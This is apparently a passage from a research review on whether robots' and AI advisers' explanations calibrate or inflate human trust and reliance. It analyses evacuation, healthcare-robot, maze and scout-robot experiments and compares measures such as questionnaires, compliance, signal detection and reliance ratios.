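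| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44.1% |

The bottom row has the strongest figure for the inflation view. The no-message group came from *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019), which also tested a silent robot that had made no mistake. With the same crowd running the other way, 45 percent of people followed that robot. So a few words about the closest exit led people to follow a robot that had just gone round in circles almost as often as one that had not, even though the words did not make it a better guide.

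Nayyar and colleagues take this as a general warning that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much, partly because a robot that can explain its behaviour seems more human and people then assume it is more capable. They add that empty or incorrect explanations may sway people too, so researchers building robots that explain themselves should study how the explanations affect people with different backgrounds and in different settings.

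The experiment supports this less firmly than the steady rise in the table suggests. The no-message group took part in an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to hear a message or no message, and the jump from 12 to 22 percent could partly reflect who signed up for each experiment. The "emergency robot" and "closest exit" messages differed significantly from no message, but the bare request and the placebic reason did not. Among the four randomly assigned groups, the only significant difference was between "closest exit" and the bare request.

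The result for the placebic message is the weakest evidence for a placebic effect. Langer claimed that an empty reason works better than no reason, so the proper comparison is with the bare request. Two more people followed the robot when it gave an empty reason than when it gave none. Following rose noticeably only when the message contained something a person might want to know in a fire, as one would expect if people attend to content. The researchers leave the effect of uninformative explanations to future work because the differences were not significant.

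A longer explanation did not make the robot more persuasive either. In a second experiment with 120 participants, the robot either used the "closest exit" message or gave a much longer account of where the emergency was, how it had learned the building's exits and how its camera helped it choose one. The long version persuaded about as many people as the short one (39 percent against 42) and added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation.

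A more modest version of the view survives. People seem to weigh what a robot tells them but accept it without checking. This is still a serious problem, because a robot that is wrong about the exits can claim to know the closest one just as confidently as a robot that is right. People would need some way to find out whether the robot's claim was true, rather than something to make them pay attention, which is what they would need if they were responding mindlessly.

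The result is also hard to call inflation because both exits were equally far away, so nobody who followed the robot made a mistake. Following it may even have been sensible, since participants could see neither exit from where they stood, the robot claimed to know the building, and its poor route to a meeting room was only indirect evidence of how well it knew the exits. People who changed their minds on hearing the claim may have responded reasonably to the little information they had.

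The participants' answers afterwards also leave it unclear whether they trusted the robot too much. Across all four messages, 38 percent believed the robot would find an exit quickly. Nayyar and colleagues do not break this figure down by message, so it is not possible to tell whether trust rose as more people followed the robot. Nearly half said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 31 percent ended up in the corridor it was pointing to.

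The team postponed the version with physical robots because of COVID-19. The delay matters more than usual here because staged and simulated emergencies have produced different results. Everyone in Robinette's staged fire followed a bad robot guide that gave no reason, while hardly anyone in Nayyar and Wagner's simulation did once there was a crowd to follow instead. Nayyar and colleagues predict that placebic reasons will be more powerful under the pressure of a real evacuation, but Langer's results for big favours suggest they will be less powerful.

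### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a situation that gives people time to think, unlike an evacuation, which is over in seconds. They showed 176 online participants a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a family healthcare robot. The robot announces that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that the medication is due at 5. Participants put themselves in the user's place and decided when to take it.

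The researchers varied how sociable and how transparent the robot was. When the user questioned the time, the less transparent robot repeated its information. The more transparent one explained in detail from its system records, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account.

Ten participants chose something other than 4 or 5 o'clock. Of the remaining 166, 68 percent followed the robot. Fewer participants followed the robot that explained itself (52 of 83) than the one that did not (61 of 83), which is the opposite of what we would expect if transparency inflated reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly either.

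Yet participants had clearly understood the explanation. With the less transparent robot, half thought the user was the most likely source of the discrepancy, for instance by misremembering the time, and only 4 of 88 thought somebody else had changed the robot's information. With the more transparent robot, 31 of 88 suspected somebody else, and the share who blamed the user fell to 22 percent. Among people who blamed the user, 87 percent followed the robot, compared with 34 percent of those who suspected somebody else.

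The explanation gave many participants a reason to doubt the schedule, and most of those who doubted it acted on that doubt. But reliance across the whole group barely changed. Twelve people followed the robot despite believing that someone had tampered with its information, and another sixteen despite believing that the robot itself was at fault. Wang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a tendency to overtrust that transparency did not remove.

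"Overtrust" may be too strong. The video never shows which time was correct, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The participants were also weighing the robot's claim against a stranger's memory, and most people would presumably defend their own more stubbornly. It was less reasonable for the twelve who suspected tampering to follow the robot anyway. On the narrower question of transparency, though, the experiment is mild evidence against the view that it leads people to rely on a robot more than they should.

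### An explanation is not an excuse

Wang and colleagues suggest that people may follow machines out of mental laziness, because accepting an instruction is easier than questioning it. They take the point from a 2021 chapter by Alan Wagner, who worked on all of the evacuation experiments above, and Paul Robinette. The chapter's title, *An Explanation Is Not an Excuse*, is the inflation view in its most persuasive form. When a robot explains why it took a wrong turn, people tend to treat the explanation like an excuse from a colleague and hold the mistake against it less. But explaining a fault doesn't fix it, and until someone repairs the robot, it is as likely to take another wrong turn as before. Dzindolet's students treated an explanation as an excuse when they kept relying on a poor aid because they knew why it was poor.

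The argument does not require people to be mindless, so the failed replications of Langer do not refute it. It also does not require the explanation to be false.

The weakness of this view is that most of the robot evidence measures only whether people complied. A rise in compliance alone does not prove inflation because, as with Mercado's planner, people may have trusted the robot too little before. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends judging explanations by both a trust questionnaire and a measure of behaviour such as compliance. That would be an improvement, but both measures could rise without showing whether the robot deserved more trust.

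A fair test needs a robot that is sometimes wrong and a better comparison than silence. Eiband and colleagues propose comparing real explanations with placebic ones, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. The robot could be made wrong if someone reran Nayyar's experiment with fire blocking its exit in half of the trials. If the "closest exit" message raised following from 12 to 44 percent whether the exit was open or blocked, 32 more of every 100 people who met a blocked exit would head towards the fire, and the message would have inflated trust. If following rose to 44 percent when the exit was open but stayed at 12 percent when it was blocked, because people could smell the smoke, the message would have made them better at using the robot. The actual experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes because the robot's exit was always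 open.

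## The view that the effect depends on whether people can check the robot

A third group of researchers thinks either of the other two views can be right, depending on whether people can check what the robot tells them. For example, people who can smell smoke behind a door do not have to rely on a robot's claim that the exit is clear. In these researchers' view, a display calibrates reliance when it makes errors easier to detect, and inflates it when it only makes the machine seem competent. Most of the experiments behind this view used software advisers, so applying it to robots is largely inference.

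### A rule for when people check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept bad advice partly by choice, because checking takes effort and may not seem worth it. In simplified form, a person checks when:

(chance the robot is wrong) × (chance that checking reveals the error) × (loss from the error) > effort of checking

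The left side is what a check saves on average. The first term is the person's estimate of the chance, so a display can change it without changing the robot. The rule treats checking as all or nothing and ignores what it takes to correct an error.

Suppose a person has a robot that carries trays of glasses across the living room, and one planned path in five would end in a collision that takes ten minutes to clear up. The person knows this, and when they check a bad path they notice the problem nine times in ten. At first they check a path by working it out from a list of coordinates, which takes three minutes. Then the robot gets a projector that draws the path on the floor, and a check takes half a minute. Later the robot starts announcing before every trip that it has found the safest route, and the person comes to believe that only one path in fifty is bad.

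| | Coordinates only | Path on the floor | Path and announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a bad path | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Average saving from a check | 1.8 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 0.18 minutes |
| Effort of a check | 3 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Does the person check? | No | Yes | No |
| Bad paths accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

Over 100 trips, a person who checks the floor spends 70 minutes in total, 50 looking and 20 sweeping up, while someone who never checks spends 200 minutes sweeping. The announcement eliminates this saving, even though the path is still visible on the floor.

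### Explanations that made bad advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied software that was about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the software's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. The software was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. About 100 participants did each version of each task.

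Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so they lost about as much accuracy on bad advice as they gained on good advice. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence averaged 89 percent accuracy, and people who also saw the words behind the recommendation averaged 88 percent.

The book reviews were an exception. When the software was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5 percent over showing its confidence alone. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people working alone usually got right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the software make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. This explanation fits the conditional view, but they proposed it after seeing the results and add that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

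Few people seem to have used the explanations for checking. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 17 people described using them to check the software's reasoning, while 29 said the explanations helped them skim the text.

### Mazes that were easy or hard to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed in earlier studies because reading them took about as much work as doing the task. They tested this with mazes, where they could vary both kinds of work. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

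The researchers registered these predictions before collecting the data:

| Comparison | Predicted overreliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path against no path, easy maze (10 × 10) | Same | Same |
| Path against no path, medium maze (25 × 25) | Lower | No clear difference |
| Path against no path, hard maze (50 × 50) | Lower | Lower |
| Highlighted path against written directions, medium and hard mazes | Lower | Lower |
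| 50 cents against 1 cent for each correct answer, hard maze | Lower | Lower |

The failed prediction is a minor problem for this view. The difference in the medium maze was in the predicted direction, and the researchers suggest that the maze was not hard enough, but they had expected it to be.

The results for written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) fit poorly with another part of the view, that hard-to-check explanations reassure people. If they did, people who had to follow the directions step by step should have overrelied more than people who saw no explanation, but they overrelied about as much. One reason may be that Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately left out features known to affect trust, such as a name for the AI or a statement of its accuracy. The experiments are good evidence that easier checking reduces overreliance, but they don't support the claim that uncheckable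 displays increase it, which depends on work like Bansal's.

In a further exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. The design is also an odd model for a real display, because software that can detect when its path crosses a wall could presumably choose a different path.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

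In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalize the maze result, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Finding a way through a large maze can mean trying every branch, but checking a proposed path only requires following it. Explanations that list what influenced the software rarely make its answer this easy to check. In one of their examples, a film review praises the special effects but ends in disappointment. The software calls the review positive and highlights the praise, which looks like good evidence to anyone who doesn't read to the end.

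Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the software's answer. In all five cases where it did, the explanation helped people and software together outperform either one working alone. It did not clearly do so in any of the other 24.

The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. Bansal's team, which included both of them, had earlier listed one of the five, a study of a quiz game, among experiments with no such improvement. The pattern is suggestive, but weaker evidence than predictions made in advance.

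Being able to tell that an answer is wrong also doesn't give a person the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell when an AI is right, though it is right only 10 percent of the time. The one who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 82 percent with the AI's help, while the one who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches only 55 percent.

### Making people think before they accept

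If people skip checks because checking takes effort, another remedy is to make them do some of the work before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The paper calls these three designs cognitive forcing.

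When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary displays and 48 percent with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with the ordinary displays and 27 percent with forcing, but people who had no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show that deciding first was the part that worked.

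Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with cognitive forcing and 56 percent without it. Their gains when the AI was wrong must have been mostly offset by worse choices when it was right. Cognitive forcing seems to have made people more reluctant to follow the AI without making them much better at judging when to follow it. The fall in overreliance was not significant either for the complete decision, which included choosing a substitute.

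### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on software mostly supports the distinction between explaining an answer and making it checkable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment on language models' answers. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer cited sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency, which is an error readers can see, like a robot's path that goes through a wall.

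Making something visible is often not enough for people to check it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that adding written or visual explanations did not significantly improve how well people separated right from wrong suggestions. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) points out that people copy one another, which the checking rule leaves out. In its simulation, making checking easier did not reduce the harm from overreliance as long as people could see others using the AI unchecked. Making the checking visible did reduce it. The simulation used no human data, so it shows only that the rule could fail in this way, but such a failure is easy to imagine in a warehouse where everyone can see a colleague let the robot proceed unchecked.

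### What a person can check about a robot

People can check a path that a robot projects on the floor, much as they can check a highlighted path in a maze. Even someone who knows nothing about robots can compare the path with the room and see that it runs under a shelf too low for the robot's tray. They can't spot a hidden sensor fault this way. If the force sensor in a gripper reads low, the robot may display a safe grip of 5 newtons while it squeezes a glass three times as hard, and the display will look the same as when the sensor works.

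Showing the robot's plan can reveal some sensor faults. If a camera misses a glass table, the planned path may run straight through it, and a person can catch the error without knowing that the camera caused it. A designer therefore has to ask whether an error will show up in something people can see for themselves. A fuller report from the faulty part will not help if it contains the same fault.

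The experiments with simulated robots fit this view reasonably well. RoboLeader's reasons mattered less once the map showed the hazards on both routes. Similarly, the highlighted path made no difference in an easy maze. The evacuation robot's claim about the closest exit persuaded people who had no way to test it. But these studies differed in their tasks, robots and participants. A stronger test would use one robot and one task, and vary only whether people could check the display.

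### Objections

A critic could object that this view can explain any result after the fact, by saying that people could check a display if it helped and couldn't if it didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues come close to this when they discuss Bansal's experiment. They suggest that explanations failed there because people could easily judge the reviews on their own, and because the arguments about the logic questions were too complicated. Both may be true, but if either an easy task or a complicated explanation can account for a failure, it is hard to imagine one that the view could not explain.

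Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how checkable a display is before they measure reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes such a score for language models, based on whether a justification helps people judge if an answer is correct. A robot designer could show a separate group some good and bad plans with the display, ask which plans are sound, and record how often people answer correctly and how long they take. This would set the values of two of the rule's terms before the main experiment begins.

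A deeper objection is that people may not weigh effort against reward at all. Buçinca and colleagues think that people seldom judge each suggestion separately and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. The effect of the 50-cent bonus is evidence against the claim that people rely only on a general impression. So is another of the maze studies, in which participants chose between more pay and more help. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions. But that study asked people to choose explicitly, which people don't do when a robot is already moving across the kitchen.

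The two accounts may be compatible if people decide once whether checking is worth the effort and then act out of habit. One of Bansal's participants tried following the software, got two wrong answers and ignored its advice from then on. A person in the habit of not checking would fail to look at the floor on the one trip when somebody had moved the table, even if a glance would have been well worth the effort. The rule would then predict people's average behaviour better than their behaviour on the occasions that matter most.

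### What the view predicts

This view can be tested if researchers measure beforehand how easily people can check the robot. A display that exposes errors should lead people to accept fewer bad plans without rejecting more good ones, whereas a reassuring display should lead them to accept more of both. The error-exposing display should help most when people would struggle to check the plan without it, and less when they have no time to look.

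If the stakes in the tray example were higher, people should look harder at the path on the floor and catch more errors. Looking harder at the grip reading would still help them very little, because checking it is very unlikely to reveal the fault. They may refuse the robot's help more often, but they will also refuse it when the sensor is working.

Fok and Weld make a prediction that would be easy to apply to an evacuation robot. They expect that if an AI claims to have found the nearest of three exits, showing its path to that exit will not help people much, because they would still have to work out the distances to the other two. Showing the shortest path to all three should help. If people followed a robot to the wrong exit as often when the map showed all three routes as when it showed only one, that would count strongly against the conditional view.

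## Measuring calibration by what people say and by what they do

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot with a faulty camera told people how confident it was. People then reported trusting it more, and they also caught more of its mistakes. A reader who looks only at reported trust may see inflation, because the camera was as bad as before, while one who looks at the mistakes people caught may see calibration.

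According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people agree with a system.

### Questionnaires

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures into what people report, how they behave and how their bodies respond. Questionnaires are the obvious place to start, since trust is an attitude and people can at least try to describe their attitudes.

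In 2000, Jian and colleagues devised a scale for measuring trust in automated systems that robot researchers still use. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) lists 12 statements that match it, each rated from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as being wary of the system or finding it deceptive, and seven express trust, such as finding it dependable. One of the seven is "I am familiar with the system", and an explanation could easily raise that rating without making anyone more confident in the robot. Some researchers shorten the scale. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) averages four adapted statements into one trust score and leaves out wariness and suspicion.

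Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (2013) comes closer to a measure that researchers can compare with a robot's actual performance. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives one of its questions as an example: "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". An answer of 95 percent is too high if the robot was reliable 80 percent of the time. But the overall score combines this question with others that can't be checked this way, and people respond after the interaction ends. Someone who trusted the robot completely in good light and hardly at all in the dark may give the same answer as someone who trusted it moderately throughout.

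The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust gives separate scores for kinds of trust that a single average would combine. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, describe trust as the expectation that another agent is reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. This matters for transparency because a robot that admits it is unsure may seem more sincere but less competent, and these changes could cancel out in an average. Even separate scores can miss a specific weakness. In one of Malle's examples, a robot can tutor a child but cannot recognise that the child is choking on a toy. A parent's high rating of the robot's competence may be accurate for tutoring but dangerously overstate its ability to notice choking.

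Questionnaire answers predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on a software adviser and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

Questionnaires about a person's general tendency to trust do worse. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed three experiments with simulated scout robots. Participants had first rated statements such as "In general, most folks keep their promises." Their scores did not predict whether they followed the robot's first recommendation in any of the experiments. In the largest, which had 198 participants, people who followed the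 first recommendation followed about 9 percentage points more of the remaining 23 than people who ignored it. This difference suggests that compliance partly reflects a habit people bring with them. The questionnaire result does not discredit questionnaires about a particular robot, since the statements concerned people in general.

### Compliance and takeovers

Researchers can easily count compliance without interrupting the task. But if a display raises compliance from 80 to 90 percent, they still need to know which recommendations people have started to accept.

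When a robot acts on its own, there may be no recommendation to follow, so researchers count takeovers instead. A supervisor who takes control from a robot seems to distrust it, and one who hands control back seems to trust it. But in a simple count, a rescue just before a collision counts the same as needless interference. Freedy and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, improved on this by scoring each decision to hand over control by its expected value, given the robot's record and the risk, so taking over from a bad robot earns credit. A low takeover count is also ambiguous, because a supervisor may leave a robot alone out of trust or because they have stopped watching. Neglect tolerance, which concerns how long a robot can go without attention, is ambiguous in the same way when researchers treat it as a sign of trust.

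### Physiological estimates

A sensor on the skin or scalp can record continuously while a person works. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* cites experiments that detected trust with 68 percent accuracy from heart rate and 69 percent from the skin's electrical activity. If people trust the robot about half the time, that is not much better than guessing. These signals also respond to stress and arousal, which a difficult task can cause even when the person trusts the robot completely.

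Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, recorded the brain activity of ten students with 62 electrodes while they supervised a simulated robot arm that stowed coloured cubes on a space station. The researchers switched the arm between 90 and 30 percent accuracy without telling the students, who could move a slider between "no trust" and "complete trust" whenever they wished. The researchers then built a separate model for each student to predict the slider's position from the brain signals. They report that patterns of coordination between brain regions predicted it better than the strength of the signal in each region.

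Even a perfect model of this kind would predict only the trust a person was about to report. People would no longer have to move the slider, but the model's predictions would reproduce any mistake in their trust. The researchers would still have to compare that trust with the arm's accuracy to find out whether it was calibrated.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates two things that compliance mixes. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Bias is how ready they are to accept advice of either kind. The usual formulas are:

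sensitivity (d′) = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A negative bias means the person leans towards accepting.

Suppose someone accepts 84 percent of a robot's correct advice and 16 percent of its wrong advice. Their sensitivity is 2 and their bias is 0. The robot then starts making a reassuring remark before giving advice, and they accept 98 percent of the correct advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice. Their sensitivity is still about 2, so they can tell correct advice from wrong as well as before. Their bias has moved to about −1, which means they need more evidence of a problem before they object. Someone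 who overrides one recommendation in five at random accepts 80 percent of both kinds and has a sensitivity of 0.

In these terms, the calibration view predicts that a display will raise sensitivity, and the inflation view predicts that it will shift bias towards accepting. One display can do both. Someone who used to reject too much good advice may benefit from accepting more advice, good and bad, so a shift in bias is not always harmful.

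If a system is usually right, people who simply become more willing to follow it will make more correct decisions, so an overall score can hide the difference between calibrated and inflated trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of a software adviser, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not correct wrong advice more often (40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

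Researchers cannot estimate sensitivity for a robot that never makes mistakes, because there is no wrong advice to reject. They also have to correct a share of 0 or 100 percent before using it, because its z value is infinite.

### Deciding before hearing the advice

When somebody follows good advice, they may have recognised that it was good, or they may have been going to do the same thing anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by having people decide first, then see the advice, then make a final decision. They count only the cases in which the advice differed from the first decision. If there are two possible answers, one of the two must then be right, which leaves four outcomes:

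| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Incorrect AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise them:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

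relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Suppose a rescue worker guesses whether each of 100 rooms is empty and then hears a search robot's report. In 20 rooms the worker is wrong and the robot is right, and the worker switches to the robot's answer in 15 of them, so their RAIR is 75 percent. In 10 rooms the worker is right and the robot is wrong, and the worker keeps their own answer in 4 of them, so their RSR is 40 percent. This worker is much better at accepting correct reports than at rejecting incorrect ones.

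A persuasive display tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this with software that explained its advice by showing examples. RAIR was higher with examples than with explanations that listed influential features, while RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like a success.

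The ratios leave out the other 70 rooms, where the worker and the robot agreed from the start. If both overlook a victim in one of those rooms, neither ratio changes. The procedure may also change the behaviour it measures, because making people answer before they see advice is one of the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce overreliance. The procedure is also hard to use with a robot that is already moving.

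Researchers have not settled on one set of terms for reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying decisions. Switching from a wrong initial answer to correct advice counts as appropriate reliance in one, correct AI reliance in another and beneficial over-reliance in the third. The review finds limited research on whether the measures are valid across kinds of task.

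### A scout robot with a faulty camera

Ning Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who studied the robot with the medication schedule) measured trust, compliance and correct decisions in the same people. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each participant searched a simulated foreign town with a scout robot on three missions of eight buildings. The robot scanned each building and called it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal in the simulation and sent the team back to the beginning. Participants learned whether the robot was right when they entered the building.

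Three of the six versions of the robot were flawless. The other three had a camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally called a dangerous building safe, but they never made the opposite mistake. About 16.7 percent of their advice was wrong, or roughly 4 buildings in 24.

Each robot, flawless or faulty, gave one of three kinds of message. Some robots gave only their verdict, others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and the rest reported what their chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. The robots generated these messages automatically from their decision-making model, a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), which assigns probabilities to things the robot cannot observe directly and chooses the action with the best expected result.

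Both additions carried information about whether the robot was right. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong verdict. A participant who heard the sensor readings could notice the same conflict and put on the gear.

| Robot | Message | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Compliance | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
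|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Verdict only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | With confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | With sensor readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Flawless | Verdict only | 6.39 | 5.82 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Flawless | With confidence | 6.18 | 5.53 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Flawless | With sensor readings | 6.57 | 6.27 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

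With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly raised trust, felt understanding, correct decisions and successful missions. Compliance rose too, but not significantly. With the flawless robot, explanations had no significant effect on any measure.

Among people who heard the robot's confidence, trust was almost exactly the same for the faulty robot (6.15) as for the flawless one (6.18). Without explanations, the ratings had differed by more than two points. People made better decisions with the faulty robot when they heard its confidence, but their trust ratings no longer distinguished it from the flawless one.

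The comparison between robots with and without explanations is less clean than the paper suggests, because the people compared signed up at different times. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), shows that the study had two rounds. The robots that gave only a verdict were in the first round, and the robots that gave their confidence or three sensor readings were in the second. The companion paper reports the same results, plus those for one more kind of message, so it is not an independent replication.

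The companion paper also reports that incomplete entries occurred only among people who received explanations. In the second round, 25 people were assigned to each robot, but the analysis included only 18 to 23 per robot. Those who skipped questions or left early may have paid the least attention. Their absence could exaggerate the benefit of explanations, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. Even if 6 of the 25 people who heard the faulty robot's confidence were missing, and all 6 had failed every mission, the group would still have succeeded in about 74 percent of missions, compared with 52 percent for the group that heard only the verdict.

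### How much wrong advice people accepted

Neither paper reports how often people accepted the faulty robot's right and wrong advice, but the averages allow an estimate. The arithmetic here is this reference's own. Let *e* be the share of advice that was wrong, *w* the share of wrong advice that people accepted, and *r* the share of right advice that they accepted. Then:

compliance = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *w*

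correct decisions = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × (1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second from the first removes the right advice and leaves:

compliance − correct decisions = *e* × (2*w* − 1)

For people who heard only the verdict, the difference is 74.2 − 71.9, or 2.3 points. Dividing by 16.7 gives 0.14, so *w* is (1 + 0.14) ÷ 2, or about 57 percent. Substituting *w* into the first equation gives an *r* of about 78 percent. For people who also heard the robot's confidence, the difference is 84.6 − 91.9, or −7.3 points, which makes *w* about 28 percent and *r* about 96 percent.

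| Message from the faulty robot | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 78% |
| With three sensor readings | 34% | 91% |
| With confidence | 28% | 96% |

The two columns moved in opposite directions, whereas a general rise in willingness to follow the robot would have raised both and general caution would have lowered both. In signal detection terms, confidence statements raised sensitivity from about 0.6 to 2.3, while bias barely changed, from −0.5 to −0.6. These values come from group averages, so they are only a rough guide to any one person's judgement.

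The estimates assume that every decision was binary, with one correct answer for each building. The companion paper supports this, since it counts a decision as correct if the participant wore the gear in danger and left it off in safety. The main paper describes correct decisions more loosely as those "ending in safety", which could include wearing the gear when there was no danger. Under that definition, some people who ignored the flawless robot's advice would still have scored a correct decision, but compliance and correct decisions were identical in all three flawless groups, as the strict definition requires.

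The estimates also assume that everyone received the same share of wrong advice. This assumption is less secure, because people who died had to start again and may have encountered some buildings more often than others. They may also have remembered which buildings were dangerous. Gurney and colleagues, whose reanalysis includes this experiment, give the faulty robot's error rate as 20 percent. At that rate, acceptance of wrong advice falls from 56 to 32 percent and acceptance of right advice rises from 79 to 98 percent, so the pattern holds. The averages alone are not enough to determine how much of it is due to chance.

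About three quarters of the improvement in correct decisions came from people rejecting fewer correct recommendations. Over 24 buildings, people who heard only the robot's verdict would have rejected between four and five correct recommendations and accepted a little over two wrong ones. People who also heard the robot's confidence would have rejected about one correct recommendation and accepted about one wrong one. Without explanations, people sometimes relied too little on the faulty robot and sometimes too much.

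Compliance would have been a poor measure of calibration, although it correlated almost perfectly (0.957) with correct decisions across all participants. Wang and colleagues attribute the correlation to the rarity of the robot's errors. The flawless robot must also have contributed, because following it was always the correct decision.

### Whether the extra trust was a mistake

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem problematic for people to trust a faulty robot more once it explains itself. They argue that the robot had become more useful, because people could now tell when to follow it. They contrast this with the aid in Dzindolet's experiment, where the explanation came before the task began and served more or less as an excuse for errors. The scout's messages came with each verdict and could expose a bad one.

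The companion paper contains good evidence for this reading. In the first round, some of the faulty robots reported only their chemical sensor and camera. The camera was the faulty part, so its report of no gunmen could accompany a right or a wrong verdict, and there was no microphone reading to contradict it. People who heard these reports rated their trust about the same as people who heard only the verdict (4.28 versus 4.31), and their decisions were correct only slightly more often (74.0 versus 71.9 percent). If giving reasons were enough to raise trust, the two-sensor reports should have raised it too.

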